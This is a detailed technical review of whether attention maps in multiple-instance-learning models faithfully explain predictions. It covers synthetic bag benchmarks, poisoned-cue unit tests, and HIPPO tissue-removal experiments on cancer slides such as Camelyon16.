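In *Is Attention Interpretation?*, Haab, Deutschmann and Rodríguez Martínez (2022) built bags of 250 instances from three kinds of data: random vectors of four numbers, MNIST images of handwritten digits, and protein measurements of single cells from breast tumours. Each kind of data had one unimportant population of instances and one or two important populations. Among the digits, for example, only 3 and 9 were important.

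In the standard task, a bag is positive if it contains any instance of one important population. The AND task requires instances of two populations, and the XOR task requires instances of exactly one of the two. Haab and colleagues motivate these two tasks with tumours, where two communities of cancer cells may help each other grow, which resembles AND, or may respond better to a drug when both are present, which resembles XOR.

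They used AUC to measure how well attention separated important from unimportant instances in positive bags, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. For each task they chose the five model designs with the best validation accuracy, as a researcher without instance labels would, and trained each design 100 times from different random starting points. They counted a trained model as bad if its attention had an AUC below 0.65, and a design as bad if at least a tenth of its trained models were bad.

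| Data and task | Mean attention AUC | Bad designs | Bad single models | Bad ensembles of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectors, standard | 0.75 | 1 of 5 | 5.3% | 0% |
| Vectors, AND | 0.59 | 5 of 5 | 69.3% | 15.3% |
| Vectors, XOR | 0.72 | 5 of 5 | 42.3% | 0% |
| Digits, standard | 0.80 | 0 of 5 | 1.3% | 0% |
| Digits, AND | 0.69 | 2 of 5 | 12.3% | 6.0% |
| Digits, XOR | 0.84 | 2 of 5 | 11.3% | 0% |
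| Cells, standard | 0.76 | 1 of 5 | 6.0% | 0% |
| Cells, AND | 0.75 | 3 of 5 | 10.0% | 0% |
| Cells, XOR | 0.77 | 3 of 5 | 10.7% | 0% |

Attention was usually informative. Only 2 of 15 designs were bad on the standard task, but 20 of 30 were bad on the AND and XOR tasks.

A model's validation accuracy was usually a poor guide to the quality of its attention. On the standard task with vectors, every model reached 100 per cent validation accuracy, yet the attention scores of one design's most accurate models differed by as much as 0.74. At least one of those models must therefore have scored 0.26 or less, which means its attention favoured the unimportant instances. For one design on the XOR task with digits, the gap was 0.83. Accuracy and attention quality were clearly correlated only on the AND and XOR tasks with vectors (0.50 and 0.65). On the other tasks, the correlation was 0.12 or lower.

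The way Haab and colleagues filled the bags probably explains much of this. In the standard task with vectors, the unimportant instances are centred on 0 and the important ones on 1, and the important ones make up about half of a positive bag. The average of a positive bag is therefore close to 0.5 in each of the vector's four numbers, against 0 for a negative bag, and random variation shifts it by only about 0.07. A model can classify nearly every bag with equal weights, so training does little to favour one pattern of attention over another. In their plots, the bad models spread attention almost evenly over most of the data. Wiegreffe and Pinter's equal-weights test was meant to detect this situation.

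A map can also have a high AUC when it gives important instances barely more weight than unimportant ones, because AUC depends only on the ranking. Suppose 125 important instances each have a weight of 0.0041 and 125 unimportant ones each have a weight of 0.0039. The AUC is 1, although the model is computing nearly a plain average. *A Multi-Dataset Benchmark of Multiple Instance Learning for 3D Neuroimage Classification* (2026) also measures the total weight on the important instances, which would be only 0.51 in this example.

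As a remedy, Haab and colleagues averaged the attention maps of 20 models. Ensembles that mixed several designs had no bad maps on seven of the nine tasks (last column of the table). Ensembles of a single design were less dependable, and 5.3 per cent of their maps were still bad on the standard task with vectors. Averaging makes sense for someone looking for new tissue markers, who wants to know where the informative instances are. It is less useful for checking a model that a hospital plans to use, since the average of 20 maps doesn't describe how any one model reached its output.

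### Evidence for and against a label

Haab and colleagues' answer key marks whether an instance matters but not which outcome it supports. In *Model Agnostic Interpretability for Multiple Instance Learning*, Early, Evers and Ramchurn (2022) distinguish the "which" question (which instances are important) from the "what" question (what outcome each one supports). Under the original rule, answering the first also answers the second, because only positive instances matter and they all support the positive label. With several classes, knowing that an instance is important is not enough to tell which classes it supports. In one of Early and colleagues' tasks, bags of digits fall into four classes: bags with an 8 but no 9 are class 1, bags with a 9 but no 8 are class 2, bags with both are class 3, and all others are class 0. An 8 supports classes 1 and 3 and counts against classes 0 and 2, but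 its attention weight is the same for all four.

Their methods need only the model's outputs. Because a MIL model accepts bags of any size, one can remove an instance and rerun the model without replacing it. The "Single" method runs the model on each instance alone. For an attention model with a linear head, this gives the score $s_k$ of the three-patch example, converted to a probability. "One Removed" measures how far the output falls when an instance is removed, and "Combined" averages the two.

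None of these methods works well when instances matter only in combination, so Early and colleagues added a method called MILLI. It draws many partial bags, runs the model on each, and fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output based on which instances were present. Each instance's coefficient is its score. LIME and SHAP work similarly but weight partial bags only by size, whereas MILLI weights them by their contents, starting from the ranking that Single gives.

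On the digit bags, Early and colleagues scored the rankings against the known answers with a measure that has a maximum of 1 and gives most credit for the top of the list. For the same attention model, the attention weights scored 0.750, Single 0.778, Combined 0.816 and MILLI 0.917. The researchers also used the colon tissue task from the 2018 attention paper, in which the bright patches had looked convincing. Attention scored 0.692 there, Single 0.847 and MILLI 0.810. Running each patch alone, as Single does, was enough on this task because the colon patches don't interact.

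Early and colleagues also removed instances in the order of each ranking and measured how much faster the output fell than with random removal. Attention scored 0.002 on the digits and 0.005 on a set of object photographs, while Combined scored 0.183 and 0.316. Attention therefore did about as well as a random order, but the test covered more than one class per bag, and attention gives the same order for every class. Removing an 8 from a bag that also contains a 9 lowers the output for class 3 but raises it for class 2, so the effects tend to cancel. The near-zero scores are strong evidence that attention can't be used to answer the "what" question, but much weaker evidence that it ranks instances badly for the predicted class.

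Hense, Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues (2024), in *xMIL*, turned such considerations into a definition. They replace the hidden instance label with an evidence score $\epsilon_k$, a number for the effect of instance $k$ on the label of its bag, and set three requirements:

- **Context sensitivity:** the score may depend on the other instances in the bag.
- **Positive and negative evidence:** the score is above zero if the instance supports the label, below zero if it counts against it, and zero if it is irrelevant.
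- **Ordering:** of two instances on the same side of zero, the one with the score further from zero has the larger effect.

Attention weights cannot meet the second requirement because they are never negative. In attention MIL, they barely meet the first, since context never changes which of two instances ranks higher.

Hense and colleagues tested the first two requirements on bags of 30 digit images. One task, 4-Bags, was Early and colleagues' task with the 8s and 9s. In Pos-Neg, the digits 4, 6 and 8 are positive and 5, 7 and 9 are negative, and a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains more distinct positive digits than distinct negative ones. In Adjacent Pairs, a bag belongs to class 1 if it contains two consecutive digits between 0 and 4, so a 4 matters only if the bag also contains a 3.

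Each instance has a ground-truth label of 1 (supporting), 0 (neutral) or −1 (opposing) for each class. The score is the average of two AUPRCs, one for ranking supporting instances at the top and one for ranking opposing instances at the bottom. The table shows the results for attention MIL, averaged over 30 trained models.

| Source of the instance scores | 4-Bags | Pos-Neg | Adjacent Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
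| Random numbers | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| Attention weights | 0.53 | 0.45 | 0.61 |
| Each instance alone (Single) | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × input | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.88 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.77 |

Gradient × input multiplies each feature by the output's gradient with respect to that feature. Integrated gradients averages these gradients along a path from an all-zero input to the real one. Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network, dividing it at each layer among the values that produced it.

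On Pos-Neg, attention scored barely better than random numbers, although the model itself had an AUC of 0.97. But half of the score is for finding evidence against a class, which attention was not designed to do. When *CAR-MIL* repeated the 4-Bags task, plain attention scored 0.87 when only supporting instances counted and 0.53 when opposing ones counted too. Single did worst on Adjacent Pairs because it gives an image the same score whatever else is in the bag. Relevance propagation was best or close to it throughout, and its lead was larger on a Transformer aggregator, where it scored 0.90, 0.92 and 0.81.

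Javed and colleagues had not found a task in practice on which an additive model is less accurate, but these bags provide examples. The additive model's AUC was 0.89 on Pos-Neg, against 0.97 for attention MIL, and 0.77 on Adjacent Pairs, against 0.88. Hense and colleagues trained the additive model with a different optimiser, which may account for some of the gap.

The correct scores in the toy bags take only three possible values, so the bags are a weak test of whether a method orders instances correctly. Hense and colleagues used removal tests on real slides to assess ordering.

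### Models that learn the wrong rule

These experiments all test the attention map. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, instead test whether the model obeys the original MIL rule, under which one positive instance makes a bag positive, whatever else the bag contains. They call their tests algorithmic unit tests, after the small checks that programmers run on software.

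In the basic test, every bag contains background instances, which are vectors of 16 numbers centred on 0. Positive bags also contain one to four positive instances, which are fairly easy to tell from the background. During training, every negative bag contains one "poison" instance centred on −10, which is even easier to spot. A model can therefore reach perfect training accuracy either by recognising the positive instances or by calling a bag positive whenever the poison is missing. At test time, the poison is in the positive bags instead. A model that learned to look for the poison then labels every bag incorrectly, while one that follows the MIL rule is unaffected.

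Attention pooling had a training AUC of 1.000 and a test AUC of 0.000, so it ranked every negative test bag above every positive one. A Transformer model and a graph network had the same AUCs. mi-Net, an older and little-used network that scores each instance separately and takes the maximum, had a test AUC of 1.000. So did CausalMIL, a recent model designed around the MIL rule.

Passing the basic test doesn't prove that a model respects the MIL rule, since one older method that ignores the rule by design passed with an AUC of 0.998. In a harder test, a positive bag needs two kinds of instance and the same poison is available. Attention pooling passed this test with an AUC of 1.000, while mi-Net, which can't represent a rule that needs two kinds, scored 0.000.

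How much a failure matters depends on the task. Raff and Holt forbid models from using evidence against a positive label, whereas Hense and colleagues require explanations to show such evidence. The two positions are compatible because they apply to different problems. Healthy tissue in one part of a lymph node is no reason to doubt a metastasis in another, so a detector can miss a small tumour on a large slide if healthy tissue lowers its logit. In predicting survival, however, a strong immune response may rightly count as evidence against an early death.

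Raff and Holt did not draw heatmaps, but their poisoned models show a limit of all heatmaps. A positive training bag contains no poison, and the model predicts positive because the poison is absent. The attention map will still have a brightest instance, as it does on a healthy slide. A map of contributions has the same problem, since it can only divide the logit among instances that are present. Removing instances wouldn't reveal the rule either, because one would have to add the poison to a positive bag and see the prediction change.

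### A wrong model or a wrong map

When an attention map highlights the wrong instances, the model may be using those instances, in which case the map is accurate and the model needs fixing. Or the model may be using the right instances and the map misrepresents it. Comparing the map with instance labels can't distinguish these cases, because the labels show which instances determine the bag's label, and the model may have learned to use different ones.

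The design of the bags can sometimes show which instances a model relies on. In Haab and colleagues' standard task, replacing the important instances in a positive bag with unimportant ones produces an ordinary negative bag. A model that classifies both kinds perfectly must be responding to the important instances, so if its attention map highlights others, the map misrepresents what the model uses. Raff and Holt's training bags contain two cues that predict the label equally well, so perfect accuracy on them doesn't show which cue the model uses. Moving one of the cues, the poison, at test time shows this without an attention map.

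Comparing several maps of one model also helps. MILLI found the right digits far better than attention did in the same trained models, using only their outputs. The models must therefore have distinguished those digits, even though the attention map did not show it. If every method gives a poor map, the result is harder to interpret. Attention MIL reached an AUC of only 0.88 on Adjacent Pairs, so some of the low scores there may be due to the model not having fully learned the rule. Even a model that classifies every bag correctly may not use the instances as the answer key assumes. A 4-Bags model could treat the digits 0 to 7 as weak evidence for class 0, and an explanation that showed this faithfully would score lower because the key counts those digits as irrelevant.

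The opposite mistake is to trust a map because it matches the labels. In *Normal Guidance is what Attention Needs*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2026) treated each CT scan as a bag and its slices as instances. Radiologists had marked which slices showed the injury or disease. As a baseline, Harvey and colleagues gave every scan a bell-shaped curve of weights centred on its middle slice, regardless of the image. The curve matched the radiologists' labels better than the weights of attention MIL did on scans of the head (an AUC of 0.850 against 0.736), the chest (0.780 against 0.558) and the abdomen (0.573 against 0.526). The curve can't explain any model, because no model helped produce it. Harvey and colleagues accept that the same caution applies to their own method, which trains attention towards a bell shape and matches the radiologists' labels even more closely.

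For a convincing test, researchers first have to change instances whose roles they know and record the effect on the model's output, without using the attention map. They can then compare the map with those effects instead of with the instances' known roles.

### From toy bags to slides

Artificial bags can show that a method fails, but not how often it will fail on tissue. One reason is that the share of important instances can differ. It was about half in Haab and colleagues' standard task, whereas the tumours in Camelyon16 are often so small that plain averaging performs close to chance. An accurate model can't spread its attention evenly there, so that failure should be rarer. It is more likely in tasks where the evidence is spread across much of the slide, as it may be for survival. Haab and colleagues found their results fairly stable when they varied the mix, but not when a population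 became extremely rare.

But weaker signals don't necessarily help attention. In *Synthetic Data Reveals Generalization Gaps in Correlated Multiple Instance Learning*, Harvey, Loevlie and Hughes (2025) designed bags for which they could calculate the best possible classifier. Newer MIL models still performed worse than that classifier after training on 10,000 bags. In the version that Harvey and colleagues later used alongside the CT scans, a positive bag has 20 to 60 instances, and a single feature out of 768 is slightly raised in 12 neighbouring instances. Attention MIL classified these bags no better than plain averaging (0.751 against 0.752, with a best possible score of 0.810). Its attention weights located the 12 instances with an AUC of 0.546, compared with a best possible AUC of 0.884.

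MILLI, the best method on Early and colleagues' digit bags, is also impractical for slides, because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of patches and the slides in Hense and colleagues' study had more than 10,000 on average. Patches are more ambiguous than digits, too. A 4 is recognisable by itself, but a single patch may not be enough to tell a benign high-grade adenoma from a cancer.

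A method that does well on artificial bags may still fail on tissue. Single, which runs the model on one instance at a time, scored between 0.77 and 0.91 on the three digit tasks with a Transformer aggregator. Hense and colleagues then applied it to a Transformer that predicts from a slide whether a head and neck tumour carries human papillomavirus. The model's output for one whole slide was close to 0, but its output for each patch run alone was between 0.95 and 0.97.

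## Removing and adding tissue in real cancer slides

Researchers can delete some of the tissue from a real slide and see whether the prediction changes. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* (Kaczmarzyk, Saltz and Koo, 2024; since revised) introduced HIPPO (Histopathology Interventions of Patches for Predictive Outcomes), a toolkit for such experiments. The paper's experiments cover metastases in lymph nodes, survival in two cancers and a gene mutation in brain tumours.

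### Editing the bag instead of the image

HIPPO works because an attention MIL model accepts a bag of any size, as in Early and colleagues' tests, and ignores the order of its patches. The toolkit deletes patch vectors from a slide's bag, or copies in vectors from another slide, and runs the trained model again. If $P$ is the original bag, $R$ the patches to remove and $A$ the patches to add, the two effects are

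$$f(P \setminus R) - f(P) \quad\text{and}\quad f(P \cup A) - f(P),$$

where $f$ is the model's output. Nobody has to paint over tissue or generate a new image, which Kaczmarzyk and colleagues wanted to avoid because the quality of generated tissue images was largely untested. The edited bag is a valid input, though it may differ from every slide the model saw in training.

A region is necessary for a prediction if the model no longer makes the prediction without it. A region is sufficient if the model makes the prediction from that region alone, or after the region is added to a slide that lacked it. Researchers use two similar scores for text models. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) defines "comprehensiveness" as the loss of confidence when the highlighted words are removed, and "sufficiency" as how much confidence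 remains when only those words are kept.

HIPPO offers several ways to choose the tissue. In HIPPO-knowledge, the user picks a region for a reason, such as a pathologist's outline of the tumour. HIPPO-attention removes the patches with the highest attention weights to show whether they raise or lower the output, which the weights alone don't show. HIPPO-search takes out each patch in turn, records the output and puts the patch back, so it needs neither an outline nor an attention map. It then permanently deletes the patch whose removal lowered the output most, and starts again with the smaller bag. A second version deletes the patch whose removal raised the output most. Both versions are greedy searches, because they make the best choice at each step without looking ahead.

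For an attention model with a linear head, the removal formula for groups of patches connects the two kinds of test. Suppose the tumour patches have a total attention weight of $a$, the model's logit for the tumour alone is $L_T$, and its logit for the rest of the slide alone is $L_R$. The logit of the whole slide is then

$$L = a L_T + (1-a) L_R .$$

Removing the tumour gives $L_R$, and keeping only the tumour gives $L_T$. An attention map shows $a$ but neither logit, so a tumour can receive nearly all the attention on a slide that the model would still classify as positive without it. If $L_T$ is negative and $L$ is positive, the formula also requires $L_R$ to be positive, so a region that isn't sufficient for a positive prediction can't be necessary for it.

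### Metastases with the tumour taken out

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained attention models on Camelyon16 with five different patch encoders. The test set has 80 normal slides and 49 with metastases, 22 of them large and 27 small. Pathologists had outlined the tumours, which cover a median of 102 patches on slides that average about 10,000 patches.

The table gives results for the best of five training runs with each encoder. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of positive slides and the share of normal slides that the model classifies correctly.

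| Encoder | Balanced accuracy | Positive slides detected | Detected from tumour alone | Called negative without tumour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UNI | 1.00 | 100% | 98% | 73% |
| REMEDIS | 0.95 | 90% | 92% | 77% (large tumours only) |
| Phikon | 0.96 | 96% | 98% | 86% |
| CTransPath | 0.89 | 86% | 96% | 92% |
| RetCCL | 0.77 | 61% | 82% | 88% |

The UNI-based model had a perfect test score but did worst once the tumour was removed. It still predicted cancer on 13 of the 49 slides, including nine of the 22 that had contained large tumours. The perfect score is slightly inflated because Kaczmarzyk and colleagues chose the best of five runs by accuracy on these same test slides, but the average across runs was still 0.98.

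The last column makes models that miss tumours look better, because a slide already classified as negative will usually stay negative. The RetCCL-based model missed 19 of the 49 tumours before any tissue was removed. If removal turned no negative slide positive, that model kept its positive prediction on about six of the 30 slides it had detected, or 20 per cent. The figure is 27 per cent for UNI and about 10 per cent for CTransPath. UNI is still the worst of the three, but by a smaller margin than in the table.

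Tissue near the tumour seems to account for many of the remaining positives. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues gradually widened the cut around the tumour outline. The UNI-based model classified 78 per cent of the slides as negative with a margin of 64 micrometres, half the width of a patch, and 88 per cent with a margin of 1,024 micrometres. The researchers also copied rings of tissue from around each tumour into the 80 normal slides. When the rings were 1,024 micrometres wide, those from 10 of the 49 positive slides led the UNI-based model to predict cancer on average, and those from five slides led the Phikon-based model to do so.

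Some rings still produced these results when they began 256 micrometres beyond the pathologist's outline, so a few cancer cells just outside the outline are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to associate the tissue around a tumour with cancer. The association may reflect real biology, since a metastasis changes the tissue around it, but a user who trusts the model to find tumour cells would want to know about it.

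Normal tissue could also make a model miss a tumour. Four of the five models detected more of the small metastases when Kaczmarzyk and colleagues deleted everything else on the slide. The RetCCL-based model detected 18 of the 27, up from nine. But UNI missed one small metastasis that it had detected on the whole slide. By the formula above, the rest of that slide must have been enough by itself for a positive prediction.

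### How much tumour a model needs

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues copied each of 49 tumours into each of 80 normal slides, producing 3,920 artificial positives. The UNI-based model detected 98 per cent of them and the RetCCL-based model 63 per cent. They then added a single tumour patch, 128 micrometres across, to each normal slide. The models based on REMEDIS, Phikon and RetCCL detected the patch on all 80 slides. The UNI-based model missed it on 33 and the CTransPath-based model on 28.

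A model that averages its patches can easily miss one of them. Suppose a normal slide has a logit of −4, and a patch added to it would score 8 alone. The patch then needs more than a third of the attention to make the logit positive. On a slide with 10,000 other patches, that is more than the combined weight of 5,000 average patches.

This result reverses the ranking by accuracy, but all 80 slides received the same patch from the same tumour. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues put other tumour patches back one at a time into slides cleared of tumour, some were enough for a positive prediction and many were not. They also added random tumour patches in growing numbers, from one to 64. The UNI-based model had the highest sensitivity in that test and the RetCCL-based model the lowest. The 80-slide test therefore shows that a model with perfect test accuracy can miss a small piece of tumour, but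 it does not show that the UNI-based model is worse than the others at finding small tumours.

Most models gained little from adding more than about 16 random patches of tumour, or 0.26 square millimetres. When Kaczmarzyk and colleagues searched for the patches that raised the output least, they could add up to 1.5 square millimetres, roughly 90 patches, before the prediction became positive. Some of these patches contained fat cells as well as tumour, but most looked much like the patches the model detected. A real tumour is unlikely to consist only of patches the model misses, so 1.5 square millimetres is a worst case.

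### A tumour hidden by fat

The CTransPath-based model missed the tumour on one slide, and its attention map was brightest over fatty tissue. The map could not show whether the fat had caused the mistake. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues outlined the fat, had two pathologists check the outline, and removed the fat patches while keeping every tumour patch. The model then classified the slide as positive, with its attention concentrated on the tumour.

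The change in the map is partly automatic, because deleting patches increases the weights of all the others. The change in the prediction is more informative. Removing the fat turned the slide's logit from negative to positive, so the model must have scored the fat as evidence against cancer. That is a reasonable way to score normal tissue, but the model gave the fat too much weight.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then copied the fat into the other 48 positive slides. The added fat turned correct predictions into misses on two slides for UNI, two for REMEDIS, one for Phikon, one for CTransPath and five for RetCCL. Fat from this slide therefore rarely causes a model to miss a tumour, even the model that it originally affected. Attention helped identify what to test with HIPPO. HIPPO also exposed a shortcut that the researchers had planted, a blue square on every normal slide.

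### High attention and predicted survival

There is no outlined region to remove for survival, so Kaczmarzyk and colleagues compared attention with the greedy search. They trained models on 1,022 breast cancer slides and 268 melanoma slides to predict a risk score between 0 and 1. They then removed the 1 per cent of patches with the most attention (usually more than 100) from each slide in the quarter with the highest predicted risk, and ran the models again.

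Removing the most attended patches raised the predicted risk on 30 of the 67 high-risk melanoma slides (45 per cent) and 102 of the 256 high-risk breast cancer slides (40 per cent), so on those slides the patches had been lowering it. Chance alone would give 50 per cent. *SCALE* (2026) still describes attention MIL as giving greater weight to regions that contribute strongly to the prediction.

Some of the bright patches that "lowered the risk" may have been weak evidence for high risk surrounded by stronger evidence, like the connective tissue in the three-patch example, rather than evidence for low risk. The risk score combines four outputs of the model, so the removal formula does not apply exactly, but the same ambiguity remains. Either way, the bright patches did not make these slides stand out as high-risk.

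Attention did much better on the low-risk slides, where the most attended patches raised the predicted risk on only 10 per cent of melanoma slides and 8 per cent of breast cancer slides. Perhaps these models mainly attend to signs of a good outcome, wherever they occur, but Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did not test this.

The melanoma model also barely predicted survival. Its concordance index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order, was 0.557, compared with 0.667 for the breast cancer model and 0.5 for guessing. The comparison with attention is still valid, because a map can be faithful or unfaithful to a poor model. But tissue that drives a poor model's risk score is an unreliable source of new markers of survival.

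Kaczmarzyk and colleagues also tested immune cells that have moved into the tumour, a marker pathologists already know. They counted a patch as containing such cells if software found more than 20 cells in it, including more than 10 immune cells and more than five tumour cells. Copying these patches from low-risk slides into high-risk ones cut the average predicted risk from 0.37 to 0.20 in breast cancer and from 0.60 to 0.25 in melanoma. Removing them from low-risk slides roughly doubled the predicted risk in melanoma, but only from 0.064 to 0.126, so other tissue on those slides must also have kept the risk low.

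The copying test lacks an important control. Tissue from a low-risk slide tends to have low-risk scores, so adding any of it to a high-risk slide should lower the average score, whether or not it contains immune cells. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did not report what happens when they copy other patches from the same slides.

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by using only each slide's own tissue. They duplicated the immune-cell patches on high-risk melanoma slides to imitate a treatment that grows a patient's immune cells in the laboratory and returns them to the body. The predicted risk fell by 11 per cent with ten times as many of these patches, and by 21 per cent with a hundred times as many. The model seems to associate the cells with lower risk, though the effect is much smaller than in the copying test. The researchers state that this experiment does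 not measure whether the treatment works.

### Overlapping patches with different effects

The sharpest contrast between attention and search comes from gliomas, a group of brain tumours. Patients whose tumour has a mutation in an IDH gene have a different outlook from those without one. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained models to predict the mutation from 873 slides, with a balanced accuracy of 0.89. They then took 38 mutation-positive slides that the models had wrongly classified as negative and asked which tissue was responsible for the error.

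Removing the 20 per cent of patches with the highest attention corrected 16 per cent of these mistakes, while removing the 20 per cent chosen by the search corrected 76 per cent. Yet the two sets of patches had a median overlap of 70 per cent. On one slide, the two maps look much alike and the sets shared 89 per cent of their patches, but removing the patches chosen by the search raised the predicted probability of a mutation from 0.24 to 0.93, while removing the high-attention patches raised it only to 0.30.

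A made-up slide with 1,000 patches shows how this can happen. The model gives the slide a logit of −1, or a mutation probability of 0.27. Each method removes 200 patches.

| Patches removed by | Number | Total attention weight | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both methods | 140 | 0.42 | −4 |
| Attention only | 60 | 0.18 | 5 |
| Search only | 60 | 0.10 | −4 |
| Neither | 740 | 0.30 | 0.6 |

The 60 patches that only attention removes are strong evidence for the mutation. Deleting them along with the evidence against the mutation leaves a logit of −0.55 and a probability of 0.37, so the prediction stays negative. The search keeps those 60 and deletes weaker opposing evidence instead, giving a logit of 2.25 and a probability of 0.90. Two maps can therefore agree on most of the bright tissue but differ on a few patches that decide the prediction.

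The difference was similar with a Transformer aggregator. The search corrected 82 per cent of the mistakes, compared with 18 per cent for attention from the last layer and 27 per cent for attention combined across all layers.

### A search judged by its own objective

These comparisons unfairly favor the search because, unlike attention, it optimizes the measure used to judge it. At every step, the search deletes the patch whose removal most raises the predicted probability of a mutation, and Kaczmarzyk and colleagues then judge it by how much that probability has risen. The survival comparison has the same flaw, since a search for patches that raise the risk will almost inevitably find them.

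The problem affects removal scores in general. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, point out that these scores depend only on the input, the ranking and the model, so anyone with access to the model can search for the ranking that scores best. For some scores, that ranking is easy to find. If the test is whether removing the top-ranked word changes the predicted class, one can remove each word separately and rank the words by the effect, and no other ranking can score higher.

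One worry is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one once people optimise for it. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) supports this worry with a method that inflates comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores by manipulating a model's confidence without changing its predictions or explanations. A search could also find combinations of features that happen to disrupt the model's predictions but mean nothing elsewhere.

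Zhou and Shah tested how serious this is by searching for the word rankings that optimised comprehensiveness and sufficiency together in film-review sentences. The search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, the best standard method. It also did better than LIME on a score it had not optimised, changing the predicted class after removing 25 per cent of the words on average, compared with 28 per cent for LIME.

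Zhou and Shah then trained models on altered data in which only planted words predicted the label. When a single word was planted, both the search and LIME always ranked it first. When texts in both classes had a whole planted sentence, the search found 67 per cent of the planted words and LIME found 72 per cent. Zhou and Shah regard this as a fundamentally different kind of test, because the explanation method has no access to the right answer and so can't optimise for it. Their results suggest that search can find good rankings, but that its lead on the measure it optimises exaggerates how good those rankings are.

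The 76 per cent for HIPPO is therefore weak evidence on whether its search explains the model better than other methods would. It does show that on most of the 38 slides, removing a particular fifth of the patches corrected the mistake. The attention map usually failed to identify such a set. This is true however the patches were found, and it matters to anyone who uses the map to learn why a prediction went wrong. The survival result is even stronger evidence about attention, because the 45 and 40 per cent come from removing only the attended patches, without any search.

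The comparisons also don't show that the search is needed. They compare a ranking without signs to a ranking with signs, so they can't separate the benefit of searching from the benefit of knowing which patches count against the prediction. In the made-up slide, the search removes exactly the 200 patches with the most negative contributions, $a_k s_k$, and a single run of the model is enough to find them. The search would have to run the aggregator about 18 million times to delete 2,000 of 10,000 patches one at a time. Because of this computation, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues left out slides with 20,000 patches or more, and they suggest deleting patches in batches.

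Kaczmarzyk and colleagues do not report the effect of deleting a random fifth of the patches. If that also corrected about 16 per cent of the mistakes, attention would be no better than chance at finding their cause. *Mitigating Spatial Blindness in Multiple Instance Learning for Whole-Slide Image Analysis* (2026) includes a random-removal control for its own model's patch scores on Camelyon16. Removing the top-scoring 10 per cent of patches cut the AUC from 0.973 to 0.835, while removing the same number at random cut it only to 0.961.

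The same idea can also test sufficiency. *A Deployment-Friendly Foundational Framework for Efficient Computational Pathology* (2026) ran trained attention models on a limited number of patches per slide, either those with the most attention or a sample spread evenly over the tissue. It concluded that attention may fail to identify the informative regions on slides without an obvious lesion.

### From one model's tissue to another's

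Kaczmarzyk and colleagues acknowledge that an edited slide may not correspond to any tissue that could exist. HIPPO also can't show which part of a patch matters, and it doesn't apply to models that use patch positions. Most importantly, it shows what a model has learned, which may be wrong about the disease. They recommend it for studying models and generating hypotheses, not as proof that a tissue feature is a marker.

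Several of the same researchers later applied HIPPO to models that predict the risk that breast cancer will return. In *Towards interpretable prediction of recurrence risk in breast cancer*, Kaczmarzyk, Van Alsten and colleagues (2026) trained attention models with 14 encoders to predict a risk score that laboratories normally calculate from gene activity. They first looked at attention maps. On slides with high predicted risk, attention was mostly on tumour tissue, but on some slides it was spread out. They call attention insufficient for interpretation and treat it as a source of hypotheses to test.

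Removing the tumour significantly lowered the predicted probability of high risk in all 14 models, so the researchers concluded that the tumour was necessary. This is a looser standard than in the metastasis tests, where the prediction itself had to change. The drop ranged from 0.12 to 1.77 standard deviations, and a model at the lower end hardly depended on the tumour. When only the tumour was left, the probability did not change significantly in seven models and rose in six of the other seven, so tumour tissue was enough to sustain most of the high-risk predictions.

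This study also gave the greedy search a better test. The researchers used one model, five high-risk slides and five low-risk slides to search for the patches that most raised the predicted risk when copied into a low-risk slide. They found 120 patches, totalling about two square millimetres of tissue, which showed irregular nuclei, dividing cells, dead tissue and few immune cells. They then copied these patches into other slides and ran models built on the other encoders, and the predicted risk rose every time.

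The search had used neither those slides nor those models, so the patches' effect can't merely be due to a quirk of the model that selected them. But the researchers did not compare them with 120 tumour patches taken at random from the same high-risk slides, so it is unclear whether the search found especially dangerous-looking tissue or whether any piece of a high-risk tumour would have raised the score.

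## Planted shortcuts: whether the heatmap shows the cue the model uses

With ordinary slides, researchers have to work out after training what a model relies on. They can instead choose a cue in advance by planting a shortcut, which means adding an artificial mark to the slides of one class so that the mark alone identifies the label. After training a model on the altered slides and confirming that it relies on the mark, they check whether its heatmap shows the mark. Two groups have done this with attention MIL on Camelyon16 and reached nearly opposite conclusions about attention maps.

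### Blue squares on tumour-free slides

Kaczmarzyk and colleagues added a blue square to all 239 tumour-free slides, to imitate a pathologist's pen mark, and left the slides with metastases unchanged. They ran one blue patch through the UNI encoder and put 36 copies of the resulting vector into each tumour-free slide's bag, which is equivalent to a square 768 micrometres wide. An attention model trained on this data had a balanced accuracy of 1.0 on the test slides, where the squares also revealed the label.

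That score doesn't show that the model used the squares, since the best UNI-based model trained on the original slides also scored 1.0. The evidence that it did comes from removing the tumours, after which the model trained with squares still predicted cancer on all 49 positive slides, whereas the best normally trained model did so on only 13. Yet the tumour received strong attention on the positive slide whose attention map Kaczmarzyk and colleagues present, so a pathologist checking that map would have found nothing wrong.

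The researchers then ran HIPPO's greedy search on the same slide to find the patches that most supported the cancer prediction. In the model trained with squares, removing a patch lowered the predicted probability by at most 0.02, compared with 0.09 in a normally trained model. The effects were spread much more evenly over the slide. The median effect was about a thousand times larger than in the normal model, where a few tumour patches affected the prediction and nearly all the others had no measurable influence. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues repeated the search on five more positive slides, and the table gives the largest effect of any patch.

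| Test slide | Normal training | Training with blue squares |
|---|---|---|
| 002 | 0.090 | 0.020 |
| 027 | 0.733 | 0.004 |
| 029 | 0.644 | 0.029 |
| 030 | 0.080 | 0.022 |
| 051 | 0.008 | 0.007 |
| 052 | 0.874 | 0.009 |

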